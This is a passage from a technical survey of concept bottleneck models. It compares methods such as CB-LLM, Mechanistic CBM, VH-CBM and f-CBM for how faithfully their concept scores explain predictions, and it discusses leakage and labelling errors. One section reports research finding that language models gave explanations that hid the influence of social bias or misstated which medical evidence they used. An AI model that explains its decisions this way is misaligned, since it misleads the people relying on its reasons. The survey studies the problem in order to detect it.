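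The reply does not distinguish between why a bird belongs to its species, which no incomplete list can explain, and why the model gave its answer. A leak-free CBM with a linear head lets a user reconstruct why the model gave its answer, even a wrong one, because the listed contributions add up to the whole output. For the hybrid, the sum also includes 500 unnamed terms. Given the two accuracy figures, the hybrid must have been right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. The named concepts probably do not account for most of those decisions. The overlap in the five largest weights does not show whether they do, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones.

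His practical argument still holds. The hybrid is better for a user who wants the right species and the chance to add what they know about the bird. But anyone who has to justify or contest a particular decision needs to know how much of it came from the unnamed terms, and the concept scores alone do not show that.

Generated concepts add a difficulty because the new training term needs true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 143 label-free concepts, and leaky models whose extra information survives an intervention again became responsive to corrections. But the "true" values there were surrogate labels from other models, which he describes as incomplete and noisy. Training on these labels teaches the head to respond to the labels those models would give. If a labelling model marks a boat wherever it detects water, the head learns to treat the boat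 score as a sign of water, so a user who truthfully reports that there is no boat will change the head's evidence about water.

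## Text classifiers whose concepts a language model both proposes and scores

Concept-based image classifiers usually use a language model to write the concepts and a different model to detect them in the images. In a text classifier, one language model can write the concepts, label every document and serve as the backbone. If that model misinterprets a concept, its labels will repeat the error, and nothing else in the pipeline can reveal it.

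Human labels could provide an outside check, but few text datasets have them. Skirzyński and colleagues listed the ten most common datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Only one of the ten, CEBaB, consists of text. It contains 15,089 restaurant reviews with four labelled concepts, and only four of the papers used it.

### Concepts from the classifier's mistakes

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues introduced Text Bottleneck Models in 2023. A language model proposes the concepts in rounds, each time after seeing texts that the current classifier gets wrong. GPT-4 then scores every text for every concept through prompting, so there is no trained concept layer. A linear head predicts the label from the scores.

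The head uses only those answers, so the model meets the use requirement. Whether it meets the meaning requirement depends on how GPT-4 answers. A scathing review that never mentions waiting times might still get a high score for "slow service" because the whole text is negative. The rounds don't prevent this, because they search for concepts that reduce classification errors, and a score that reflects the general mood of a review reduces those errors very well. BC-LLM's search has the same weakness.

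The method was also expensive because it needed several GPT-4 queries for each text, including each new text that the finished model classified. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that this limited the method to about 250 texts from a dataset.

### Five steps to a cheaper bottleneck

Sun and colleagues wanted to train on DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, with 476 concepts. Asking a language model about one concept in one text at a time would take 266,560,000 queries. Their classifier, CB-LLM, avoids these queries as follows:

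1. **Concept generation.** ChatGPT lists features typical of each class, in one query per class. For film reviews, the prompt gives four examples of features of a negative review and asks for 100 more. With the same number for positive reviews, that makes 208 concepts.
2. **Similarity scoring.** A sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, encodes each text and each concept. The concept's score for the text is the product of the two: S(x)ᵢ = E(cᵢ) · E(x). This took about 1.6 hours for DBpedia, while a language model needed 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 of its texts.
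3. **Automatic concept correction.** A rule changes some of these scores before training, using the class of each text.
4. **Bottleneck training.** A concept layer on top of a pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa or GPT-2, learns to reproduce the corrected scores. The language model's own weights change as well.
5. **Sparse head.** The system sets negative concept scores to zero, because a negative score might mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. A sparse linear head then learns the classes.

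The finished classifier meets the use requirement, since its head takes only the concept scores as input. The same paper also describes models that write text, which don't meet the requirement. A handful of concepts can't determine the next word, so these models also use a layer of unnamed numbers, which is a side channel. To test whether the concepts still mattered, the researchers set one concept to a high value and checked whether the model wrote about it. On DBpedia, it did so 21% of the time, and 76% of the time after they trained the unnamed layer to hold no information about the concepts.

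### A correction that uses the class label

The third step replaces the score of concept i for a text x with class label y by

S(x)ᵢ if S(x)ᵢ > 0 and concept i came from the list for class y, and 0 otherwise.

The correction therefore uses the class label, setting the target to zero for every concept from another class's list, regardless of the text's content. This resembles VLG-CBM's class-dependent labelling of images but is stricter, because each concept here belongs to exactly one class.

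The table shows the effect on "Overpriced", a concept from the list for negative reviews. The reviews and similarities are invented.

| Review | Class | Similarity to "Overpriced" | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb ramen, but far too expensive | positive | 0.60 | 0 |
| Far too expensive, and the ramen was cold | negative | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The waiter was rude | negative | 0.10 | 0.10 |
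| Lovely staff | positive | 0.08 | 0 |

Before the correction, the two reviews that complain about the price have the highest scores. After it, the review about the rude waiter has a higher target than the first review, even though only the first complains about the price. The target is above zero only for the two negative reviews, so it reveals the class, which an accurate record of price complaints would not do. The training targets therefore contain leakage, as defined earlier.

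The correction removes one fault. Sentence encoders respond strongly to topic, so a review that praises low prices may get a fairly high similarity score for "Overpriced". If that review is positive, the rule rightly sets the score to zero. But it also sets the score to zero for every positive review that complains about the price.

The accuracy figures are for models built on RoBERTa and show how much the class label contributes. For the fourth column, the team imitated earlier systems by having the language model Llama3-8B label the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset.

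| Dataset | Similarity scores only | With the correction | Labels from Llama3-8B | RoBERTa without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| AG News (four topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

Adding the class to the targets would raise accuracy even if no score became a more accurate measure of its concept. The improvement therefore doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the correction repairs inaccurate concept scores. Without the correction, CB-LLM did worse on three of the four datasets than the model trained on Llama's labels for 1,000 texts. The accuracy is genuine, because the model receives no class label when it classifies a new text, but the label affects what the concept layer learns to detect.

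Results with GPT-2 as the backbone support the same conclusion. Making the head sparse lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points without the correction and by at most 0.02 points with it. If each concept score already indicates the class, a head needs very few of them. Replacing the concepts with random words, as De Santis and colleagues did with VLG-CBM, would show how much the concept names contribute, but the paper does not include this control.

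### Reasons that fit the class but not the text

The appendix lists the top five reasons for three randomly chosen texts from each dataset. One Yelp reviewer complains that a $25 haircut now costs $32. The model's top reason for "negative" is "Inefficient payment systems", followed by "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". "Overpriced" is one of the model's concepts, but it isn't among the five. For a review by a diner who liked the sushi and helpful staff, the reasons include "Responsive concierge service" and "Engaging podcasts".

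Nearly all these reasons fit the predicted class, and many have nothing to do with the text. Scores that partly encode the class would produce this pattern, but so would crude similarity scores. Explanations from a model without the correction would help separate the two causes, but the appendix includes none.

Sun and colleagues obtained better evidence by deleting the concept "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed the predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly implying "overpriced". Deleting "Unappetizing food" changed the predictions for 370 reviews, and the separate model classified 313 of them (85%) as implying that concept.

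This is the closest the paper comes to an outside check on meaning, and it suggests that the "Overpriced" score does respond to complaints about price. But in 564 reviews, the score changed the classifier's decision without a clear complaint about price. The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other negative reviews also implied "overpriced". The test also includes only reviews that the score helped classify as negative, so it provides little evidence about satisfied customers who found the place expensive, whose complaints the correction had erased from the training targets.

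### What the crowd workers judged

Sun and colleagues describe their human study as an evaluation of faithfulness. It had two tasks, and three crowd workers answered each question.

In the first task, called activation faithfulness, workers saw a concept and the five texts with the highest scores for it. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts matched the concept. The study covered the five most active concepts in each dataset, so each average below is based on 15 ratings.

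| System | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM with the correction | 3.47 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Comparison system | 3.47 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

This task tests meaning, because workers compare a concept's scores with its name. But it covers only the 20 most active concepts, and only the texts at the top of each ranking. The correction leaves the order of texts within a class unchanged, so the best matches stay at the top. For example, the top five texts for "Good breakfast options" are about breakfast. A positive review that complains about the price would have a low "Overpriced" score, so no worker would see it, and the task can't detect the fault that the correction introduces.

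In the second task, called contribution faithfulness, workers saw a text, the predicted class and the top five reasons from each of two systems, and chose the better explanation. The task used five texts per dataset. Workers preferred CB-LLM in 50% of the answers and the comparison system in about 29%. The published shares add up to only 92%, so these figures are approximate.

This second task measures plausibility, because the workers had no information about what either model had computed. One option for explaining a choice was that the reasons were more relevant to the prediction. A list of features typical of the class would meet that criterion whether or not the text mentions them.

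It is also unclear what CB-LLM was compared with. The main text names the model trained on Llama's labels, but the appendix describes a baseline that used random texts in the first task and random concepts in the second. A sample question in the appendix seems to fit the random baseline better, since it explains a negative prediction by "Excellent odor removal" and "Clean and inviting ambiance". If the appendix is right, the study shows only that CB-LLM's explanations are better than chance.

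### Fixed questions and a written rule

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a language model that answers questions with numbers instead of text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three types of question. Jev answers a yes-or-no question with the probability that a statement is true, a choice with a probability for each option, and a rating with a position on a scale that the developer has described. OpenAI followed in October with a service that supports the same three types and also accepts images (Willison, 2026, *Release*).

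Researchers call these typed decision models. The developer writes the questions and a rule that turns the answers into an action. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* gives the example of a blog that treats a comment as spam if the probability exceeds 0.8. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a concept bottleneck model (CBM), with the questions as its concepts and the rule as its head.

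Suppose a shop automatically pays a refund if the probability that "the customer is requesting a refund" is above 0.85 and the probability that "the product arrived damaged" is above 0.80. For one message, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.88, so the shop pays the refund.

The system meets the use requirement if the rule takes only the answers as input, which a developer can confirm by reading the code. It can also meet the coverage requirement by construction, because two answers and two thresholds are enough to reproduce the decision. A rule that combines hundreds of answers is harder for a person to follow. A system can also meet both requirements without explaining its decision if its only concept is the decision itself, as when the developer has the model answer "Should the shop pay a refund?" and uses that answer as the output.

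Jev's design doesn't guarantee that its answers reflect what a question means. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, Jev can misclassify information or respond to a question's literal wording instead of its intent. TypeSafe's founder writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that the model can't hallucinate. It can't invent sentences, but it can still give a high probability to a false statement. He also says that the company trains Jev for calibrated decisions. When a calibrated model gives statements a probability of 0.9, about 90% of them are true. But calibration doesn't show which evidence the model used. If 90% of angry customers want a refund, a model that detects only anger could give each of them a 0.9 probability of wanting one and be perfectly calibrated.

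A written rule has one advantage over a trained head because it can't adapt to misnamed scores, so wrong answers lead to wrong decisions that the developer can notice. It works like the oracle head of Schmalwasser and colleagues if the rule is correct and nobody tunes the thresholds until the results look right.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested written rules on a different task, checking whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. A board is valid if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid, so the rule is known exactly. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy, a CBM with a trained head lost about five, and a CBM with the written rule lost none.

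The price is that small errors add up. If each of m answers is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a valid board is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

If each of 27 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 24%. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the same problem in document checking, where many conditions must hold at once.

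Decision models also weaken the case for similarity scores. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens (word fragments) and can answer many questions about a text in one request. If a DBpedia entry has 100 tokens and each question has 15, asking all 476 questions about all 560,000 entries would cost about $170. A designer could therefore afford to ask about every concept in every text without using the class label.

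### Editing one concept in the text

Since human labels are scarce, another way to test a text model is to change one thing in the input and see how the output changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) built such a test for language models' free-text explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man (A) or a 26-year-old woman (B). Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose candidate A, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

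The full method automates this comparison. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the question with one value changed. It also writes versions that leave the concept out. The model under test answers each version several times. Matton and colleagues then calculate two numbers for every concept:

- The causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after an edit and the answers before it. This measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if they are identical.
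- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.

For the gender swap, the divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 0.42

while the explanation-implied effect is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter. Questions contain few concepts and answers vary, so the team pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found explanations that hid the influence of social bias, and others that misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

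Applied to a CBM, the test could show more, because the concept scores are visible. For a linear head with weights wᵢ, the change in a class's output after an edit is exactly

Δu = Σ wᵢ × Δsᵢ

where Δsᵢ is the change in the score of concept i. Suppose a review complains about the price, the staff and the wait, and the second model removes only the complaint about the price. The numbers are invented.

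| Concept | Score before | Score after | Weight for "negative" | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.70 |
| Rude staff | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.48 |
| Slow service | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Total | | | | −1.63 |

The "Overpriced" score falls, as it should. But the complaints about the staff and the wait remain in the review, yet those two scores account for 57% of the change. They evidently respond to the review's general tone as well as to their own concepts. CB-LLM's correction could be expected to cause this because it trains all the negative concepts to rise and fall with the class. The test can also check coverage. If changing something not on the concept list, such as the reviewer's dialect, changes the prediction, the named scores contain an unlisted feature.

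### Edits that change more than one concept

Matton and colleagues assume that one can change each concept without affecting the others. This assumption is hard to defend in their own example. In one of GPT-3.5's explanations, the age of 54 is a sign of work experience, so changing the age also changes how much experience a reader would infer. The measured effect of "age" then includes the effect of experience.

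Generated concept lists make the problem worse because many of their concepts overlap. CB-LLM's Yelp list includes "Overpriced", "Excessive fees" and "Great value for the price". An edit that turns a complaint about the price into praise should change at least two of these, so a change in a second score isn't necessarily leakage. Telling the difference again requires labels for which concepts are true of the edited text.

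A rewrite can also change the tone, length or vocabulary of a text. One control is to have the second model rephrase the review without changing any concept, and measure how much the scores change. Edits can also miss a reason when another reason is sufficient by itself. If a rule rejects any parcel that is damaged or late, and a parcel is both, editing out the damage doesn't change the decision, even though the damage was a sufficient reason. When a classifier is 99.9% certain, removing its main reason may barely change the probability, so for a CBM it is better to measure the change in the output before the softmax.

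The choice of editor matters most when one language model has already written and scored the concepts. If that model takes "slow service" to mean any unpleasant visit and also does the editing, it will remove every sign of an unpleasant visit when asked to remove slow service. The score will then fall, and the model will pass the test despite its mistake. An editor from a different developer is less likely to share the mistake, and people can check a sample of the edits with far less work than it takes to label a whole dataset.

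## Methods meant to restore faithfulness

Researchers have proposed fixes for most parts of the pipeline. Some methods take the concepts from a trained network instead of asking a language model what a class usually looks like. Others bring back a small number of human labels, or change the training objective or the head. Nearly all still rely on a model to name or label the concepts, so the hardest requirement to meet and check is still that each concept matches its name.

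### Finding features before naming them

A generated list can include concepts that a network can't detect and omit features that it relies on. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the usual order in *Discover-then-Name*. They first found patterns that CLIP already detects, then named them and used them as the bottleneck.

CLIP's individual features are hard to name because one feature often responds to several unrelated things. Rao and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the features a into a longer list h and then rebuilds the features from that list:

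h = ReLU(W_E a)

â = W_D h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of h to zero for each image. If this works, each entry responds to one recognisable thing, such as stripes, fog or sleeping animals.

Each entry of h has its own column in W_D, which is the pattern the entry adds to the rebuilt features. The method names each entry without a language model, by choosing the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to that column from the 20,000 most common English words. The entries of h serve directly as concept scores, and a sparse linear head learns to predict each dataset's classes from them.

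This method avoids surrogate labels and repairs the mismatch between the concept list and the backbone, because every concept score comes from something CLIP detects. With one version of CLIP, the model classified 72.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier without a bottleneck. However, when the bottleneck contains thousands of concepts, this accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

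The concept names are the weak point. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the images that activated each concept most strongly. They rated the images as more consistent, and the names as more accurate, than those for CLIP's raw features. But they often found no common theme in the images when the chosen word was a poor match for the concept's column. The names are also limited by the vocabulary. When the team removed "bridge" from it, two concepts for different kinds of bridge were renamed "prague" and "lisbon".

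On a set of scene photographs with human attribute labels, the team measured the overlap between the named concepts and those labels, as a share of all the attributes in either set. Discovering the concepts first gave an overlap of 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from matching CLIP's image vectors directly to the attribute names.

Better evidence comes from a dataset that pairs land birds with land backgrounds and water birds with water backgrounds in training, but mixes the pairings in testing. The team trained a model with five concepts per class and then deleted every concept that didn't describe a bird. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Deleting the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were accurate enough to separate most bird concepts from background concepts. But after the background concepts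 were deleted, accuracy was still higher for water birds on water (91.4%) than on land, so some of the remaining "bird" scores may also have responded to the background.

De Santis and colleagues later ran the method on other datasets, with about five concepts contributing to each prediction. Some of these concepts made no sense as explanations. For a correctly classified melanoma, the two concepts that contributed most were "magnesium" and "ted". The model also misclassified a great grey shrike as a flycatcher, partly because of "kramer" and "flea".

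### A name as a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues' own system, Mechanistic CBM, applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that has already learned the task, so the concepts come from the features that network uses. On birds, the autoencoder used an average of about eight active entries per photograph, and the rebuilt features retained about 98% of the network's accuracy. The rest of the procedure has five steps:

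1. The system discards entries that almost never respond to an image.
2. GPT-4.1 names each remaining entry. It sees ten images that activate the entry strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Some of the second ten look similar to the first, which encourages a specific name.
3. The system merges concepts whose names are nearly identical.
4. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each concept as "present" or "absent". Half of them activate the entry and half don't.
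5. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the network's frozen features, and a sparse head learns the classes from the new scores.

Rao and colleagues skip the last two steps and use the autoencoder's entries as the scores. De Santis and colleagues decided against this because they treat an entry's name as a hypothesis about what the entry detects, and such hypotheses are hard to confirm.

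Suppose an entry responds to water, and the ten images given to GPT-4.1 all show ducks on a lake. GPT-4.1 might name the entry "webbed feet". If the entry itself were used as the concept score, every bird near water would appear to have webbed feet. Mechanistic CBM instead has GPT-4.1 check 1,000 photographs for webbed feet, then trains a new score on those answers. If the answers are right and don't depend on the background, the new score can measure webbed feet even though GPT-4.1 misnamed the entry.

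The drawback is that the new score no longer has to track the original feature, because training never uses the entry's values as a target. The entry only determines which images GPT-4.1 labels and which 25 example images it is given while labelling them. If the name is accurate, the new score and the old feature should mostly agree. In the duck example they would differ, and the explanation would mention feet although the original network had used water. De Santis and colleagues don't report how closely the new score and the old feature agree.

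An explanation from Mechanistic CBM describes the new model rather than the original network. The paper presents these models as interpretable approximations of the original networks, but similar accuracy doesn't show that two models compute their predictions in the same way.

The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5, or about five contributing concepts per prediction. The VLG-CBM row uses the version that checks every concept in every image, which required too much computation to run on ImageNet.

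| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a bottleneck | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| Discover-then-Name, larger CLIP backbone | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.12% | 64.55% | n/a |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

Mechanistic CBM has the highest accuracy of the concept-based models on all three datasets. Its lead over Discover-then-Name is partly due to the backbone, because Discover-then-Name requires CLIP while the other methods used networks trained on each task.

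Mechanistic CBM's concept layer also predicted its labels well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 90.0% on birds, 80.6% on skin lesions and 88.9% on ImageNet. VLG-CBM's area was 73.4% on skin lesions and lower still on birds. But each system was tested on its own concepts, with labels from its own labeller. The higher figures show that Mechanistic CBM's concepts are easier to learn from the backbone. They don't measure whether GPT-4.1 labelled the concepts correctly.

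For skin lesions, some of the names concerned skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly altered its appearance, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change. The names were useful in another case, where the diagnostic model mistook a lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's contribution to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

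Mechanistic CBM improves coverage, since a handful of concepts accounts for most of each prediction. But the earlier experiment with random words found that it doesn't remove leakage. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a concept layer has learned a concept or something that tends to occur with it.

Gong and colleagues combine parts of both approaches. They run a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features, as Rao and colleagues do, but have a multimodal language model name each entry in the resulting dictionary from the images that activate it most.

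### Spreading a few expert labels

Human labels address what a concept means more directly, and experts may not need to label every image. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues introduced VH-CBM, which takes expert labels for a few hundred images and estimates the concepts in every other image from its similarity to the labelled ones.

The method first uses CLIP to turn every image into a vector. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby known values, then spreads the labels through this space. How much a labelled image a affects the prediction for an image b depends on their distance:

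K(a, b) = α² × exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2ρ²)

The method learns two settings, α and ρ, which control the strength and reach of this influence. Suppose both are 1, and a new photograph lies at a distance of 0.5 from a photograph labelled "red beak" and 2 from one labelled "no red beak". The values of K are 0.88 and 0.14, so the nearer labelled photograph has about six times as much influence. If both labelled photographs were at a distance of 4, K would be 0.0003 for each, so the prediction would fall back on a learned average and the method would report high uncertainty.

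That uncertainty shows users which concept scores to distrust and lets the system consult experts about the most uncertain concepts. A linear head then learns to predict the classes from the estimated scores, using all the training images.

Debole and colleagues use only the arrangement of the image vectors, which they consider more reliable than CLIP's individual scores for how well a picture matches words such as "red beak". The method therefore also works with DINOv3, which has no text encoder.

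The experiments started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for 340 in total. With the first 40, less than 1% of the bird training set, the CLIP version's concept F1 was about 32% higher than that of CLIP's own similarity scores. Its concept F1 rose on every dataset as labels were added. The table shows the average concept F1 with no expert labels, with 340 labelled images and with all images labelled. The no-label column gives the best result among LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM.

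| Dataset (training images) | No labels | 340, ordinary CBM | 340, VH-CBM with CLIP | 340, VH-CBM with DINOv3 | All images, ordinary CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (48,000) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (25,000) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions (7,000) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB (4,800) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On the rendered shapes, where the automatic labellers had done badly, labels for 0.7% of the images closed most of the gap to full supervision. On skin lesions, 340 labelled images were enough to match full supervision. With DINOv3's vectors, a simple linear classifier trained on the expert labels did as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and skin lesions, so the labels probably account for most of the gain on those two datasets.

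The bird result is less conclusive because all birds of a species have the same attribute labels, so it may only reflect how well DINOv3's vectors group species.

VH-CBM largely fails to fix leakage. Debole and colleagues measured disentanglement, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a concept's score contains less information about unrelated concepts. On CelebA, VH-CBM's disentanglement was 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3, compared with 0.75 for the fully supervised CBM. The researchers suggest adding training terms to discourage leakage in future work.

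The amount of labelling required also limits the method to fairly short lists of concepts. Labelling 112 attributes in 340 photographs takes 38,080 answers, although asking only about uncertain concepts reduces the number. For the 4,523 concepts in the label-free ImageNet model, 340 images would need about 1.5 million answers.

A cheaper option is to borrow human labels from a different collection of images. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how this can fail, using a known result about moving a model from one set of images to another:

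J_task ≤ J_aux + ½d + Ω + λ

J_task is the average concept error on the images of interest, and J_aux is the error on the borrowed ones. The term d measures how easily a classifier can tell the two collections apart, and Ω accounts for the limited sample. λ is the error that remains even with the best single rule for both collections. The paper treats this error as negligible if the concepts mean the same in each. A designer can estimate d without concept labels for the images of interest. A large d warns that the concept error could be large, but the formula gives only an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller.

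### Penalising leakage in training

The minimal CBM described earlier penalises everything in a score that the concept's label doesn't explain, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also restricts how much information the scores can hold. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise one kind of excess information, which is information about the class. Their model, f-CBM, classifies texts or pairs of texts and images. For each concept, it adds the following term to the training objective:

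leakage term = ((I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) ÷ H(y))²

Here ĉ is the model's score, c is the concept's label and y is the class. The term is zero when the score and the label carry the same amount of information about the class. Standard estimates of mutual information sort scores into bins. A slight change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the estimate doesn't indicate which way to adjust the score during training. Moreau and colleagues instead place a smooth curve around each score, so the estimate changes gradually as the score changes.

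They also replace the linear head. Each concept score passes through a learned curve for each class, and the class output is the sum of the results. A user can still see each concept's contribution, though it is no longer the score multiplied by a weight. They make this change because training may distort a concept score to compensate when a class depends on the concept in a way that a straight line can't represent.

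The table compares f-CBM with a jointly trained version of Label-free CBM. Leakage is the average excess information about the class, as a share of the total uncertainty about it. N24News consists of four categories of news articles with pictures, and the bird test uses only 15 species.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a bottleneck | Label-free accuracy | Label-free leakage | f-CBM accuracy | f-CBM leakage |
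|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.212 | 90.6% | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.383 | 99.2% | 0.003 |
| N24News | 98.5% | 98.1% | 0.388 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| CUB | 91.3% | 69.8% | 0.063 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

Measured leakage nearly disappeared on the first three datasets, with little loss of accuracy. On N24News, the leakage term reduced leakage by 73% on average, and the new head reduced it by 30% and halved the concept error. With a larger backbone on birds, however, an independently trained CBM leaked less than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045), although it was 13 points less accurate.

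These results depend on how c, the "true" value of each concept, was defined. On N24News, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the concepts, and c was the sum of two similarity scores, one from CLIP for the picture and one from a sentence encoder for the text. For birds, c was the similarity score from a CLIP model first trained on the human attribute labels. Leakage therefore means information beyond what these scores contain, and errors in the scores don't count as leakage.

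The penalty can push a correct score towards the labeller's mistake. Suppose half the articles are about sport and half about food, so the class carries one bit of information. A correct record of which articles discuss "athletic performance" carries 0.5 bits about the class, because many sports articles are about contracts or transfers. The labeller's similarity score responds to anything related to sport and carries 0.9 bits. A model that copies the similarity score has a leakage term of (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0, even though its score holds 0.4 bits more than the true concept does. A model that measures the concept correctly has a term of (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16.

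Moreau and colleagues also tested corrections on N24News, and only f-CBM's accuracy kept rising as they replaced more scores. However, the replacement values were the same similarities from the labeller, so the result shows that f-CBM's head works well with those values. A journalist who knew what an article was about might enter different ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that systematic labelling errors make concept scores unfaithful even without leakage.

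### A side channel that exists only during training

If a concept list is incomplete, training tends to encode the missing information in the named concepts' scores. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) add a temporary side channel to their text classifier, CT-CBM, to carry that information during training. They delete the channel at the end, so the finished model meets the use requirement.

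A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, tags every text with topics. The method groups similar topics into concepts and adds them to the bottleneck one at a time, starting with those that most affect the original classifier. At each step it measures the side channel's importance:

importance = |r| ÷ (|r| + Σ|contributionᵢ|)

where r is the side channel's contribution to a class. Suppose the side channel contributes 2 and the sizes of the concept contributions add up to 6. Its importance is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. When the average importance stops falling, the method treats the list as complete, picks the version with the lowest importance, and removes the side channel.

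With BERT as the backbone, the finished models used only 10 to 13 concepts, which makes coverage much easier to achieve. Their accuracy was within about a point of the original classifier's on three datasets, but fell from 62.7% to 57.5% on medical abstracts.

The importance measure can't distinguish a complete concept list from a leaking one, because the side channel contributes little in both cases. Moreau and colleagues, three of whom had worked on CT-CBM, later extended the method to images and measured its leakage. With the smaller backbone, leakage was 0.244 on AG News, 0.448 on DBpedia and 0.377 on N24News, about the same as for Label-free CBM. CT-CBM's accuracy also fell when they corrected its concepts.

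An example from Bhan and colleagues suggests that concept names can also be wrong. In their news classifier, the concept "Financial terms related to money" is an important reason for predicting "science and technology", and "internet" is one of the words that activate the concept.

### Removing redundant concepts from the head

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* keeps CLIP similarities as the concept scores but changes how the head combines them. An ensemble of decision trees learns to predict the class from these scores, and a mathematical decomposition then rewrites the ensemble as a sum of curves, normally one per concept. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the scores, the ideal decomposition gives a concept its own curve only if its score adds information about the class that the other scores lack.

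The paper tested this by adding fake concepts, made by mixing the scores of real ones with noise. With an average of five concepts per class on ImageNet, fake concepts made up 72% of those a sparse linear head selected and 3.8% of those the new one selected. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. On birds, the share of fake concepts fell from 72% to 24%, but accuracy also fell, from 44.1% to 40.4%.

The theorem concerns the information in the scores and doesn't address whether each score measures the concept it is named after. If the "white belly" score is the only one that responds to tree bark, it adds information about the species, so the head keeps it. The paper acknowledges that scores can still carry unintended information about the class.

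Its more useful contribution to faithfulness is a way to choose which concepts to show. It looks for a prime implicant instead of listing the largest contributions. A prime implicant is a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other concepts take, and that loses this guarantee if any concept is removed.

The woodpecker from the first worked example illustrates this. The second column shows how much each concept adds to the woodpecker's lead over the cardinal. The third shows the lowest value the concept could contribute on any image, using invented numbers.

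| Concept | Contribution to the lead | Lowest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| white belly | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| pointed crest (absent) | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| cone-shaped bill (absent) | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| red head | 0.4 | −0.3 |

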